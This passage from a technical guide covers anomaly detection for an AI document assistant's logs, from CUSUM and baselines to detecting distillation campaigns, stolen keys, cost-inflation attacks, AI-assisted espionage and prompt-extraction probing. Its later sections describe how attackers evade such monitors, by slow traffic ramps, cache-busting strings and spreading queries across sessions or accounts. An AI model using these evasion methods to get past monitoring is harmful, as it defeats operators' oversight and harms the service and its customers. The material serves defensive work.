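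Each of the 168 hours in a week occurs only once a week, so eight weeks of records contain only eight examples of each. Public holidays look like outages. The switch to summer time also causes problems, because the records use universal time while customers start work by local time. An operator with little data can instead estimate one factor for each hour of the day and one for each day of the week. This requires 31 numbers rather than 168, but it assumes that Saturday has the same daily pattern as Tuesday, only scaled down.

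### Limits taken directly from past data

An empirical quantile requires no assumption about the distribution of the data. The operator sorts past observations and sets the threshold at the value that, say, 99.9% of them fell below. If the future resembles the past, one healthy minute in a thousand will exceed the threshold, which means about 1.4 false alarms a day.

Extreme quantiles are hard to estimate because they depend on very few observations. Four weeks contain 40,320 minutes. The 99.9th percentile depends on the highest 40 of them and the 99.99th on the highest four, so one unusual afternoon can determine the threshold. Seasonal baselines make the problem worse, because four weeks provide only 240 minutes for each hour of the week, too few to estimate a one-in-a-thousand value.

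### Several signals at once

Some faults show up only when signals are compared with each other. The number of output tokens normally rises and falls with the number of requests. If both are two standard deviations above normal, the assistant is probably busy. If requests are two above and tokens are two below, the model may be returning short refusals or error messages, but neither signal alone would trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations.

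The Mahalanobis distance D accounts for relations between signals. It uses the list of signals x, their averages μ, and their covariance matrix Σ, which records each signal's variance and how each pair of signals varies together.

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two signals with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the squared distance is (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.9, the busy assistant has a distance of about 2.1 and the faulty one about 8.9. For two normally distributed signals, a limit of about 3.4 gives the same false-alarm rate as the three-sigma rule, so only the faulty assistant raises an alarm.

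The matrix grows quickly with the number of signals. For 20 signals, it has 210 separate entries to estimate, and a few outliers in the training data can distort many of them. The engineer also can't tell from a large distance alone which signal to look at first.

An isolation forest scores an observation by how few random cuts separate it from the others, without estimating the signals' averages or covariances. The software takes a random sample of past observations, picks a signal at random, cuts the sample in two at a random value of that signal, and repeats this on each part until every observation is alone. Each series of cuts forms a tree, and the software builds many trees. An unusual observation ends up alone after few cuts because it has few neighbours. If a is the average number of cuts an observation needs and c is the expected number for a sample of that size, the score is 2 to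 the power −a/c. For samples of 256, c is about 10.2, so an observation that needs ten cuts scores about 0.5 and one that needs four scores 0.76. The method can handle a service that has two normal states, such as office hours and a nightly batch job. It does not use the order of events in time, and the operator still has to pick a threshold.

### Adding up small deviations: CUSUM

A lasting fault may never push any single minute past the three-sigma limits. Operators can add other rules, such as an alarm after seven minutes in a row above average. These rules catch small shifts sooner, but according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, they also make false alarms much more frequent. A better solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in *Biometrika* in 1954 and which adds up the deviations from the average.

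Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The sum S starts at zero. At each step the detector adds the latest z-score and subtracts an allowance k, and it raises an alarm when S reaches the threshold h.

*Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) derives the formula by comparing two hypotheses. Suppose a fault would move the average z-score from 0 to δ. If the signal is normally distributed, the likelihood of an observation z under the fault, divided by its likelihood in healthy operation, is exp(δz − δ²/2). The logarithm of that ratio is δ(z − δ/2), and for independent observations the logarithms add up. The running total of z − δ/2 is therefore proportional to the evidence for the fault, which is why k should be half the shift that the operator most wants to detect.

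Nobody knows in advance when a fault will begin, so the detector resets its sum to zero whenever it would turn negative. The sum then never has to rise by more than the alarm threshold h for an alarm to fire. Without the reset, a healthy week would build up a large negative sum that a later fault would have to cancel first.

Suppose k = 0.5, h = 5, and a fault raises every z-score to exactly 1.5, which for the document assistant means 238 requests a minute instead of 208. Each step adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to S, so S reaches 5 and the alarm fires at the fifth step. Some descriptions require S to exceed h, in which case it fires at the sixth. A three-sigma rule never fires on this fault because the z-scores stay below 3.

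Real data are noisy, so the three-sigma rule does eventually fire. If the z-scores vary around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, each has a 6.7% chance of exceeding 3, and the first alarm takes 15 minutes on average. For CUSUM, Maghsoodloo gives Siegmund's approximation for the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. The approximation uses Δ, the true shift minus k, and b, which is h + 1.166.

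average run length ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

For a shift of 1.5, this gives a delay of about 5.7 minutes. For healthy data, where Δ is −0.5, it gives about 940 minutes, so a CUSUM on one signal would raise a false alarm roughly every 16 hours. Raising h from 5 to 7.4 makes false alarms about eleven times rarer, or one a week, but lengthens the delay for the same fault only to about 8 minutes. This is because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows linearly. The best value of h depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a minute's delay.

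The textbook compares average run lengths for detectors that detect both rises and falls. A CUSUM needs a second sum to detect falls, and adding it halves the time between false alarms. The moving average in this comparison uses λ = 0.2, with limits about 2.9 of its own standard deviations from normal.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Moving average |
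|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the three-sigma rule, with fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule is faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so operators often run both. These figures assume that observations are independent and normally distributed. In real traffic, a busy minute usually follows another busy minute. Such runs push the CUSUM total up, so false alarms are more frequent than in the table.

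The textbook also works through a simulated series in which the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh value. The three-sigma rule does not fire on any of the eight remaining values, while CUSUM fires at the fifth value after the change and the moving average fires at the third. One series is little evidence of whether CUSUM or the moving average is generally faster, and the table shows them to be nearly equal.

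After an alarm, an engineer can also use the sum to estimate how large the shift is and when it began. The estimated shift is k + S/N, where N is the number of steps since the sum was last zero. In the worked example, this is 0.5 + 5/5 = 1.5, which is the true shift, and the estimated start is five minutes before the alarm. The engineer can then look for whatever changed at that time.

When engineers restart a service after a repair, they may want a more sensitive detector in case the repair failed. The textbook describes a head start, which begins the sum at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, and shortens the average time between false alarms only from 465 observations to 430.

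CUSUM can track spread as well as level. If answers become erratic, with many very short and many very long ones, their average length may not change. To detect this, the textbook uses a method from Hawkins that sums a rescaled square root of the absolute z-score, which rises when values move away from the centre in either direction. The method detects a 50% increase in standard deviation after about 19 observations, compared with 103 for fixed limits on the same quantity.

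### Predicting normal from the current load

A seasonal baseline defines what is normal for each hour. A conditional baseline also accounts for anything else that legitimately affects a signal. The detector predicts each value from these factors, subtracts the prediction from the observed value, and monitors the difference, called the residual.

The document assistant's model call in the tenant example took 5.4 seconds to produce 180 tokens, or about 30 milliseconds a token. At that speed, a 900-token summary takes 27 seconds. A fixed limit of 20 seconds would flag every long summary but miss a short answer that took 15 seconds instead of five. A limit on the difference between the actual time and the time predicted from the token count avoids both errors.

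Du, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a much more detailed system of this kind, *LatencyPrism*, at Alibaba Cloud. It monitors the servers that run language models and attaches to them without code changes or restarts. A model first processes the whole prompt (the prefill stage) and then generates tokens one step at a time (the decode stage). The server handles many requests together in a batch. LatencyPrism focuses on the duration of each decode step, because prefill times vary widely with how much of the prompt is already cached. It also leaves out the time requests spend waiting to join a batch, which depends on the state of the whole service.

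The prediction depends mainly on how much data the hardware has to read. For every token it generates, the model reads stored values for all the earlier tokens of each request, so the main input to the prediction is the number of requests in the batch multiplied by their length so far. The time should in theory grow in proportion to this product, but the server overlaps calculation with communication and other processing, and the slower of the two determines the duration. A plot of time against the product therefore has a bend.

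A simple polynomial formula explained only 5.6% of the variation in step times on real production data. Du and colleagues instead used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. These explained 96.3% of the variation, with an average error of about 6%. A version with more inputs had an error of only 1.5%, but its most important inputs described how one particular piece of server software schedules its work. Du and colleagues rejected it because those details can change and because an alarm tied to a hardware limit is easier to act on.

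The detector then calculates how much longer each step took than predicted, as a proportion of the predicted time, counts faster steps as zero, and averages the last ten values. An alarm fires when this average exceeds the mean error in the training data plus three standard deviations, or a fixed maximum if that is lower. Continuous monitoring uses less than 0.5% of processor time. Detailed tracing adds about 7% overhead, so the system can leave it off until an alarm fires.

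Alibaba has run LatencyPrism on thousands of AI accelerators for more than six months, but Du and colleagues measured its detection performance on faults they created deliberately. These faults overload processors, lower clock speeds, force memory onto disk and saturate the connections between chips.

| Alarm rule | Precision | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sigma, single steps | 0.960 | 0.996 | 0.84% | 0.978 |
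| Three sigma, average of ten | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.59% | 0.985 |
| Fixed 15%, average of ten | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.00% | 0.997 |

F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score, where 1 is best. The fixed 15% limit scored higher than the three-sigma limit that Du and colleagues chose as the default. They argue that a fixed limit would not suit every production workload, while the three-sigma limit adapts without manual tuning. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it. They also describe the single-step rule as using the fixed 15% limit in the text, but label it as dynamic in the results table.

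The faults were probably easier to detect than many real ones, since a crude 15% limit found nearly all of them. The reported rates imply that about one in six test measurements was faulty. If only one in a thousand were faulty, the same detector's precision would fall from 97% to about 14%. The paper does not report how many real incidents LatencyPrism caught or missed during its six months in production.

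An operator who rents a model can't see batches or hardware, but can still predict duration from the token counts in each span. The prediction will be less accurate, because the provider's other customers also affect how long an answer takes.

### Too little history

A new customer has no baseline. If days are alike and independent, the chance that a healthy day sets a record after n earlier days is 1/(n + 1). A rule that flags every record would therefore raise a false alarm on the fifth day for 20% of healthy new customers.

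Even a hundred measurements leave the estimate of the standard deviation quite uncertain. In the textbook's simulation of estimates from 25 groups of four or five measurements each, half of the estimates are too low, and a tenth are more than 10% too low. If the estimate is 10% too low, the three-sigma rule operates at 2.7 true standard deviations, which raises the document assistant's false alarms from about four a day to ten.

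The textbook's remedy, from Gandy and Kvaløy, is to widen the limits until the false-alarm target holds with 90% probability despite the uncertainty. In its example with 100 past observations, the multiplier for a moving average rises from 2.94 to 3.38. According to the textbook, this slows detection only slightly. With five observations, the limits would have to be so wide that very few anomalies would cross them.

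The operator can also borrow data from similar customers and give that data less weight as the new customer's own records accumulate. Suppose a law firm averages 660 requests a day over its first three days, while comparable firms average 300. If the operator counts the group's average as seven days of data, the firm's starting baseline is (3 × 660 + 7 × 300)/10, or 408 requests a day. A legitimate firm that is twice as busy as its peers will trigger false alarms for the first few weeks.

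Attackers can exploit the gap by opening new accounts, which have no history. Strict fixed limits for new accounts reduce the damage but also hinder a genuine customer who uploads an entire archive in the first week and starts asking questions about it.

### Heavy tails

Many signals have far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. For example, many answers are short and a few are very long. If the logarithm of answer length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an upper three-sigma limit on the length itself flags 1.8% of healthy answers, compared with 0.135% if the length were normally distributed. With 300,000 answers a day, that is about 5,400 false alarms instead of 405.

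If the detector takes logarithms first, the rate drops back to 0.135%. But the three-standard-deviation limit is then 20 times the median length, so the detector misses an answer ten times as long as usual, which the limit on raw length would have caught. Empirical quantiles also cope with heavy tails if the operator has enough history to estimate them.

A single huge value can also push a CUSUM past its threshold, even though the CUSUM is meant to detect lasting shifts. To prevent this, the operator can cap each z-score at 3. With k = 0.5, each observation then adds at most 2.5, and an alarm needs at least two observations. The cap also makes the CUSUM slower to react to a sudden large change, so a separate rule is needed for spikes.

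### Updates that change what is normal

Normal behaviour can change suddenly when a provider replaces a model or the operator rewrites the assistant's standing instructions. If the hourly average answer length usually has a standard deviation of 10 tokens, a harmless increase from 180 to 240 tokens gives a z-score of 6, and every customer's detector may fire within the hour.

The operator can keep a separate baseline for each version of the model and its instructions, since baselines often don't transfer from one model to another. The responding-model field identifies the model, but the operator has to add a version label for the instructions. LatencyPrism needs about 1,000 samples, or some minutes of traffic, before its predictions settle. It also settled quickly when fitted to a larger model on different server software. Baselines for each hour of the week take much longer to relearn, and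 a fault or attack in the meantime may go unnoticed.

A trial release shortens this period. If the operator sends 5% of requests to the new version for a day, the resulting 15,000 requests are enough to estimate the overall averages before the full switch. They aren't enough for a separate baseline for each small customer, and the trial delays the full release by a day.

A more serious drawback of an automatic restart is that if the update itself broke something, the detector will learn the fault as normal. If the new version returns empty results for 5% of searches, the new baseline will include that rate. LatencyPrism (Du et al.) reports this limitation, noting that it may not flag a performance problem that was already there when it collected its training data. An engineer therefore has to compare the old and new baselines and approve the difference, which takes time at every release.

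### Attacks in the training data

Hostile sessions make up 0.1% of the document assistant's records. If an anomaly score ranked every hostile session above every honest one, a threshold at the 99.9th percentile of past sessions would flag the top 100 sessions a day and catch every attack. An operator who assumes that the extreme values in the past data came from honest sessions might raise the threshold to the 99.95th percentile to save work. The system would then flag only the top 50 sessions a day and miss half the attacks, even with a perfect score.

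Medians and median absolute deviations barely change when 0.1% of the data is hostile, so they are a good defence against thinly spread attacks. They fail for an account that an attacker has used from the start, because most or all of its history is hostile.

The operator can also train the baseline only on observations that raised no alarm. This keeps a flood of requests out of the baseline, but it also keeps out the higher traffic after a successful launch, so the alarms continue until somebody confirms that the change is harmless.

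Choosing how quickly to update the baseline involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the detector compares each minute's requests with an exponentially weighted moving average of earlier minutes, in which the newest minute has weight λ. It fires when the difference exceeds 60 requests, which is three standard deviations. If traffic rises by d requests every minute, the difference approaches d/λ but never exceeds it. An attacker who keeps d at or below 60λ can therefore increase traffic indefinitely without triggering an alarm.

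| | Fast updating (λ = 0.1) | Slow updating (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of alarms after a lasting jump of 100 requests a minute | 5 | 51 |
| Steepest steady rise that never raises an alarm | 6 more each minute | 0.6 more each minute |
| Extra requests a minute after an hour of that rise | 360 | 36 |

If the baseline updates quickly, a launch causes only five minutes of false alarms, but a flood of the same size also counts as normal after five minutes. An attacker who raises traffic gradually can also take it from 208 to 568 requests a minute within an hour. Slow updating limits the attacker to 244 requests a minute but causes 51 minutes of false alarms after every genuine jump in traffic.

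A second detector with a fixed baseline closes much of this gap. Without noise, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 that measures against the original 208 would catch the rise of six a minute in its seventh minute. But ordinary growth also moves traffic away from a fixed baseline. If the assistant's business grows by 1% a week, normal traffic reaches about 230 after ten weeks, more than one standard deviation above the baseline, and the CUSUM then raises false alarms several times an hour. The operator therefore has to update the baseline every few weeks and check the newer data for attacks each time.

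## Prompt bursts: attack, fault or popularity

A baseline for requests per minute covers only one kind of burst. A burst can also appear in the number of tokens, which the operator pays for, or in the number of similar prompts, since someone who wants to copy a model or extract a secret tends to send many versions of the same one. Any one of these three counts can jump while the other two stay close to normal.

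Suppose the document assistant normally receives 200 requests a minute at a certain hour. If each request uses 2,330 tokens, like the question about a tenant's notice period, the total is 466,000 tokens a minute. Both counts typically vary by about 20% from minute to minute, and no more than five prompts in a minute closely resemble each other.

| What happens in the minute | Requests | Tokens | Near-identical prompts |
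|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 200 | 466,000 | 5 |
| Trainees ask 200 extra short questions | **400** | 546,000 | 5 |
| One user submits ten very long documents | 210 | **1,466,000** | 5 |
| A script sends 30 versions of one prompt | 230 | 536,000 | **30** |

In each case, only the count in bold is far from its baseline. An operator who monitors only requests would notice the trainees and miss the other two cases.

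A counter is enough to track requests and tokens, but detecting near-identical prompts requires a measure of similarity. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings, a and b.

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the prompts have little to do with each other. The detector counts the recent prompts whose similarity to another exceeds a limit. It misses paraphrases if the limit is too high, and counts all questions about leases as copies of each other if the limit is too low. It also has to leave out the assistant's standing instructions, which are the same in every request and would make all prompts look alike.

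### 300 requests where 200 are normal

Suppose 300 requests arrive in a minute when the baseline is 200. If requests arrived independently at a constant average rate, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation would be √200, or about 14, and the z-score would be 100/14, or about 7, which would almost never happen by chance. But if the standard deviation measured at this hour over past weeks is 40, the z-score is only 2.5, and the three-sigma rule does not raise an alert.

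Counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts are overdispersed. One reason is that the underlying rate changes, because of deadlines, the weather or a meeting that has just ended. If Λ is the rate in a given minute and N the number of requests, then

variance of N = mean of Λ + variance of Λ

The total variance here is 40², or 1,600. Poisson noise accounts for 200 of it, and the remaining 1,400 would mean the rate itself has a standard deviation of about 37.

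Requests also arrive in clusters. Suppose 140 of the 200 requests per minute come singly, and the other 60 come from programs that send an average of three batches of 20. The single requests contribute 140 to the variance and the batches contribute 3 × 20², or 1,200, so the standard deviation is about 37 even though the average rate never changes.

An operator who assumes a Poisson distribution would set the upper three-sigma limit at 242 requests. With a true standard deviation of 40, about one healthy minute in seven exceeds that limit. Using the measured standard deviation raises the limit to 320. Even this is a little too low, because overdispersed counts usually have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. Under a negative binomial distribution, a standard model for such counts, about 0.4% of healthy minutes exceed 320. That is about one every four hours, three times the rate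 for a normal distribution.

Longer windows help only a little when shifts in the request rate last as long as the window, because such shifts don't average out. Over ten minutes, Poisson noise shrinks to about 2% of the total. But if the rate is constant within each window, the standard deviation of the ten-minute total is about 377 on a mean of 2,000. Ten minutes at 300 requests per minute would score about 2.7, hardly more than a single minute at that rate.

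Explaining some of the variation, with a baseline for each hour or a prediction from other signals, works better, as does counting requests in smaller units, such as accounts. If all 100 extra requests come from one account that normally sends two a minute, with a standard deviation of three, that account's z-score is 33.

### Copying a model by mass querying

Distillation campaigns can send millions of prompts. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It interpreted the coordinated timing of DeepSeek's accounts as load balancing, which means dividing work among accounts to get more done and avoid detection. Moonshot used different types of account and several access routes, which made it harder to see that the accounts were connected. Anthropic matched request metadata from that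 campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A sudden switch by many accounts at once is easy to measure from the requested-model field, but honest customers also hurry to try new models. Anthropic has since built classifiers and what it calls behavioural fingerprinting to detect these campaigns. Part of this work is detecting prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step, because that reasoning makes good training data.

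Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar case, in which attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The attackers instructed it to keep its "thinking content" in the user's main language, and Google believes they wanted to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning, but it doesn't name the signals they used. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) cautions that the figures come from Google's assessment of threats to its own products.

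A campaign of that size would be hard to see in the document assistant's total traffic. Spread evenly over a week, 100,000 prompts add about ten requests a minute, a quarter of a standard deviation. But if they all contain the same unusual instruction, prompts with that instruction rise from roughly zero to about ten a minute, and a count of near-identical prompts would detect the campaign quickly.

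The campaigns have continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributes distillation attacks in that period to seven Chinese labs and links the largest to Alibaba.

### Stolen keys

Someone who steals an API key can use a model at the key owner's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a black market in stolen keys. Attackers regularly take them from One API and New API, platforms popular with people in countries that censor online services, by exploiting default passwords, weak authentication and other publicly known flaws.

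Google also investigated Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. It actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and projects behind it. Google presents the case as evidence of the demand for keys, but does not say whether Xanthorox's own keys were stolen. It also gives no request counts or losses, so the case does not show how large a burst stolen keys can cause.

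The best way to detect a stolen key is to compare its traffic with its own history. Suppose a small customer's program sends 300 requests a day, all in office hours and from one network. A thief then uses its key to send 3,000 requests in one night. That adds only about six requests a minute to the service's total traffic, but it stands out against the customer's baseline for those hours, which is close to zero. The requests would probably also come from a new address, and might lack the conversation identifier that the customer's software normally attaches. A careful thief could copy the identifier's format and work in office hours, but would still have to keep the volume down to escape notice.

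### Requests built to run up cost

Some attackers try to run up the operator's bill. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this "denial-of-wallet" and lists it with prompt floods among threats to availability. An operator who pays per token may reach a spending limit long before the servers run out of capacity.

Such attacks may hardly change the number of requests. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt to list ten tasks, divide each into ten subtasks, search the web for every subtask, and repeat until the agent finds an impossible task. One round takes 100 searches. If each leads to a model call as large as the tenant question, a single request uses 233,000 tokens before the second round begins. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps and watching for requests that exceed 100,000 tokens.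 They also recommend measuring the fan-out ratio (the number of tool calls per prompt) and the number of calls waiting in the queue.

A very large upload can delay other users' requests even before the model receives it, because splitting the text into tokens can tie up the server's processors. Typical signs are a jump in request size from kilobytes to megabytes, slower tokenisation, and more error codes for rate limits or an unavailable service.

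Attackers can also bypass the cache. Many services save money by storing answers and reusing them when the same question returns. An attacker can prevent this by adding a different random string to each copy of a question that takes a lot of computation to answer. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the share of requests answered from the cache drops from 40% to 2%. The model then has to answer 98% of requests instead of 60%, which is 63% more for the same total. A count of near-identical prompts would still reveal the repetition, because the copies' embeddings are almost the same.

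An honest user with a lot of work can also be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues propose comparing each user's cost with the number of tasks completed. If both triple, there is probably nothing wrong.

### Espionage at machine speed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack in which speed was part of the evidence. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group broke into a handful of them. In a typical sequence, the model spent one to four hours searching a target for weaknesses and writing an attack, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

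At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, far faster than anyone could type. The model also took in much more data than it wrote, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. The ratio of input to output tokens is easy to compute, but it needs a baseline for each application. The document assistant, for example, normally takes in 12 tokens for every one it writes, because it reads passages from leases.

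Anthropic cites the request rate and the imbalance of data mainly as evidence that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work alone. Its only explanation of the detection is that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered it. The attackers had posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests and split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate. This fits the argument for looking at activity over time, but Anthropic doesn't give a threshold or the time from the first request to the alarm.

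Legitimate programming agents also send several requests a second, so a high rate shows only that the requests are automated. The operator needs other evidence to decide whether they are hostile.

### Probing for refused content

A user who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, and a script can do this hundreds of times. The records then contain a run of related prompts, often with many refusals. The total may be too small to count as a burst for the whole service, so the detector has to compare successive prompts.

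In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) study attackers who extract a confidential document or code through a series of harmless-looking questions. In one of their examples, the secret is a nine-digit project code. An attacker who knows only its length faces a billion possibilities, or about 30 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least 30 such questions. More generally, a secret with H bits of uncertainty takes at least H/b questions if each answer reveals b bits on average. The attacker can ask less revealing questions to look more innocent, but then needs more of them.

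Their detector, FocusTrack, computes several features of the conversation.

- How improbable each question is under a language model of typical user requests.
- How similar each question is to the one before it.
- Whether a question contains phrases or encodings common in prompt injection.
- Whether the model refuses, or quotes internal documents that the user didn't ask for.

A simple classifier combines these features. Balashov and colleagues trained and tested it on honest and hostile conversations they had created in their laboratory, and compared it with a rule triggered by suspicious keywords or many refusals.

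| Detector | Detection rate at 10% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords or refusals | 60% | 40% |
| FocusTrack | 90% | 75% |

The paper's introduction gives a detection rate of 96% at 5% false alarms, but its results give 75%. The paper does not report the number of conversations, and several of its citations are to the wrong works. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real traffic. If the results are correct, the 5% setting would flag about 5,000 of the document assistant's honest sessions a day, along with 75 hostile ones. Balashov and colleagues also assume that genuine users often change topic or accept the first answer, but a lawyer looking for one clause in a long contract may well do neither.

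*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate detector, AdvGuard, against attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. A classifier first checks each prompt individually. If the prompt passes, AdvGuard compares the prompt's embedding with those of earlier prompts in the session and links it to the most similar one if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The software sets this threshold by measuring how similar 10,000 varied, harmless prompts are to each other.

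Repeated rewording produces a growing cluster of linked prompts. AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each cluster and uses a statistical test to look for unusually large totals. A small neural network then examines how the prompts in a flagged cluster connect, because an honest user who edits one text many times may also produce a large cluster.

In tests with four kinds of attack and five sets of harmless prompts, AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of hostile prompts and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. It added about 33 milliseconds per prompt. False alarms were most frequent on school mathematics problems, perhaps because they resemble each other. One prompt in ten was hostile in these tests, a far larger share than the document assistant's one in a thousand. The cluster analysis starts only after 30 linked prompts, so in a three-request session AdvGuard would use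 only the first classifier. An attacker can stay below 30 by opening new sessions, and Nayan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks spread across sessions or accounts.

### Bursts without an attacker

Harmless bursts of prompts can look as dramatic as harmful ones on a chart of requests. The number of accounts involved, the variety of prompts and the timing of errors often help to distinguish the two.

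| Cause | Accounts | Prompts | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Many, each at an ordinary rate | Varied | Many new users |
| Retry storm | Many | Exact copies | Errors come before the burst |
| Batch job | One | Same question, different documents | Often starts at a regular time |
| Agent loop | One | Same call again and again | Calls belong to one trace |

A retry storm begins when requests fail and programs automatically send them again. If every program retries up to three times and half of all attempts fail at random, each request causes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 attempts on average, so 200 requests a minute become 375. In a complete outage, they become 800, or 3,200 if a gateway between the program and the model also retries three times. The extra load can keep a service down after the original fault has gone. Programs can reduce the problem by waiting longer after each failure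 and adding a random delay so that they don't all retry at once.

Errors that come before the burst point to a retry storm, but a genuine surge can also overload the service, cause errors and then set off retries. Token counts can help identify a retry storm, because failed requests usually produce no output, so requests rise much more than output tokens.

A batch job is the hardest of these to distinguish from an attack. If a customer asks the same question about 5,000 contracts overnight, the count of near-identical prompts triggers an alert, just as it would for distillation or bulk copying. The operator can check whether the contracts belong to that customer and whether the job has run before. If it hasn't, asking the customer may be quicker. Operators can also let customers register large jobs in advance, though anyone who takes over an account could register one too.

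An agent can get into a loop without any hostile prompt, for example when a search returns nothing and the agent keeps repeating it. A limit on steps stops the loop without the operator having to identify the cause first. But a low limit will also interrupt long tasks that were making progress.

### Grouping across accounts

Spreading activity over many accounts makes every per-account count less useful for detection, so the operator also needs counts for groups of linked accounts.

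Suppose 50 accounts each normally send 15 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 6, and one day they each send 20. Each account's z-score is 0.8, which is ordinary. Together they send 250 more requests than usual. If the accounts vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is 6√50, or about 42, so the group's z-score is 5.9.

Activity is correlated across honest accounts in one company, because they share deadlines and holidays. With a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, the standard deviation of the total rises to about 139 and the z-score falls to 1.8. As with total traffic, the operator has to measure how much real groups vary, or it will mistake busy offices for coordinated attacks.

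The detector has to form the groups before counting. One simple method weights each shared attribute by its rarity, for example by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to those sharing the attribute. On a service with 20,000 accounts, a payment card used by four of them gets a weight of about 12. A network address shared by 2,500, perhaps because they use the same internet provider, gets 3. The detector adds up the weights for each pair of accounts and links the pair if the sum exceeds a threshold. Adding the weights assumes that the attributes are independent, which is often untrue, since colleagues tend to share both an address and a payment card.

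Timing can also provide evidence that accounts share a source. Most accounts are busy at the same hours, so the detector first subtracts each account's normal pattern and then checks whether the remaining rises and falls coincide. Load balancing can leave a less obvious sign, a total that is too steady. If a script sends exactly 100 requests a minute and assigns each to one of 50 accounts at random, every account looks irregular, with about two requests a minute. But their total is always 100, while the total for 50 independent users would vary by at least ten or so. The attacker can remove this sign by varying the overall rate.

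Comparing every pair of accounts takes a lot of computation and produces mistakes. Among 20,000 accounts there are about 200 million pairs, so a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million creates about 200 false links. It is better to compare only accounts that already share something, such as a card or a cluster of similar prompts. A single false link can still merge two large groups, so an operator who automatically blocks whole groups may cut off many honest customers.

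Blocking accounts one at a time doesn't end a large campaign either. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a reseller's network, another takes its place. The operator can recognise the replacement by comparing it with the other accounts in the network, for example by checking whether it continues the same series of prompts.

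## Retrieval errors: failures, empty results and wrong documents

Request counts don't show whether retrieval found the right documents. Retrieval can go wrong in four ways, some much harder to detect than others.

| Kind of error | Example for the tenant question | Field that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard failure | The search times out, or the store refuses access | Error type |
| Empty result | The search finishes but returns no passages | Length of the document list, if recorded |
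| Low match scores | The search returns five passages about parking | Scores in the document list, if recorded |
| Wrong document | The search returns the notice clause from a lease that a newer one has replaced | None |

The error type is the only one of these fields that software records by default. OpenTelemetry standardises just one label for it, a fallback for errors that fit no other category, so one store may report a denied request as `403` and another as `PermissionDenied`. The operator has to group both under one category before counting them.

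A keyword search returns nothing if no document contains the words, but an embedding search ranks every passage by similarity and returns a fixed number of the closest ones, however distant they are. An embedding search returns nothing only if the store is empty, a filter removes everything, or no passage reaches a minimum score set by the operator. Without a minimum score, a half-loaded index produces low scores instead of empty results.

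These fields don't show whether a document is wrong, because the match score measures how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether it is true or current. An old lease may score as high as the new one, since the two share most of their wording. OpenTelemetry doesn't specify fields for each document's date, version or author.

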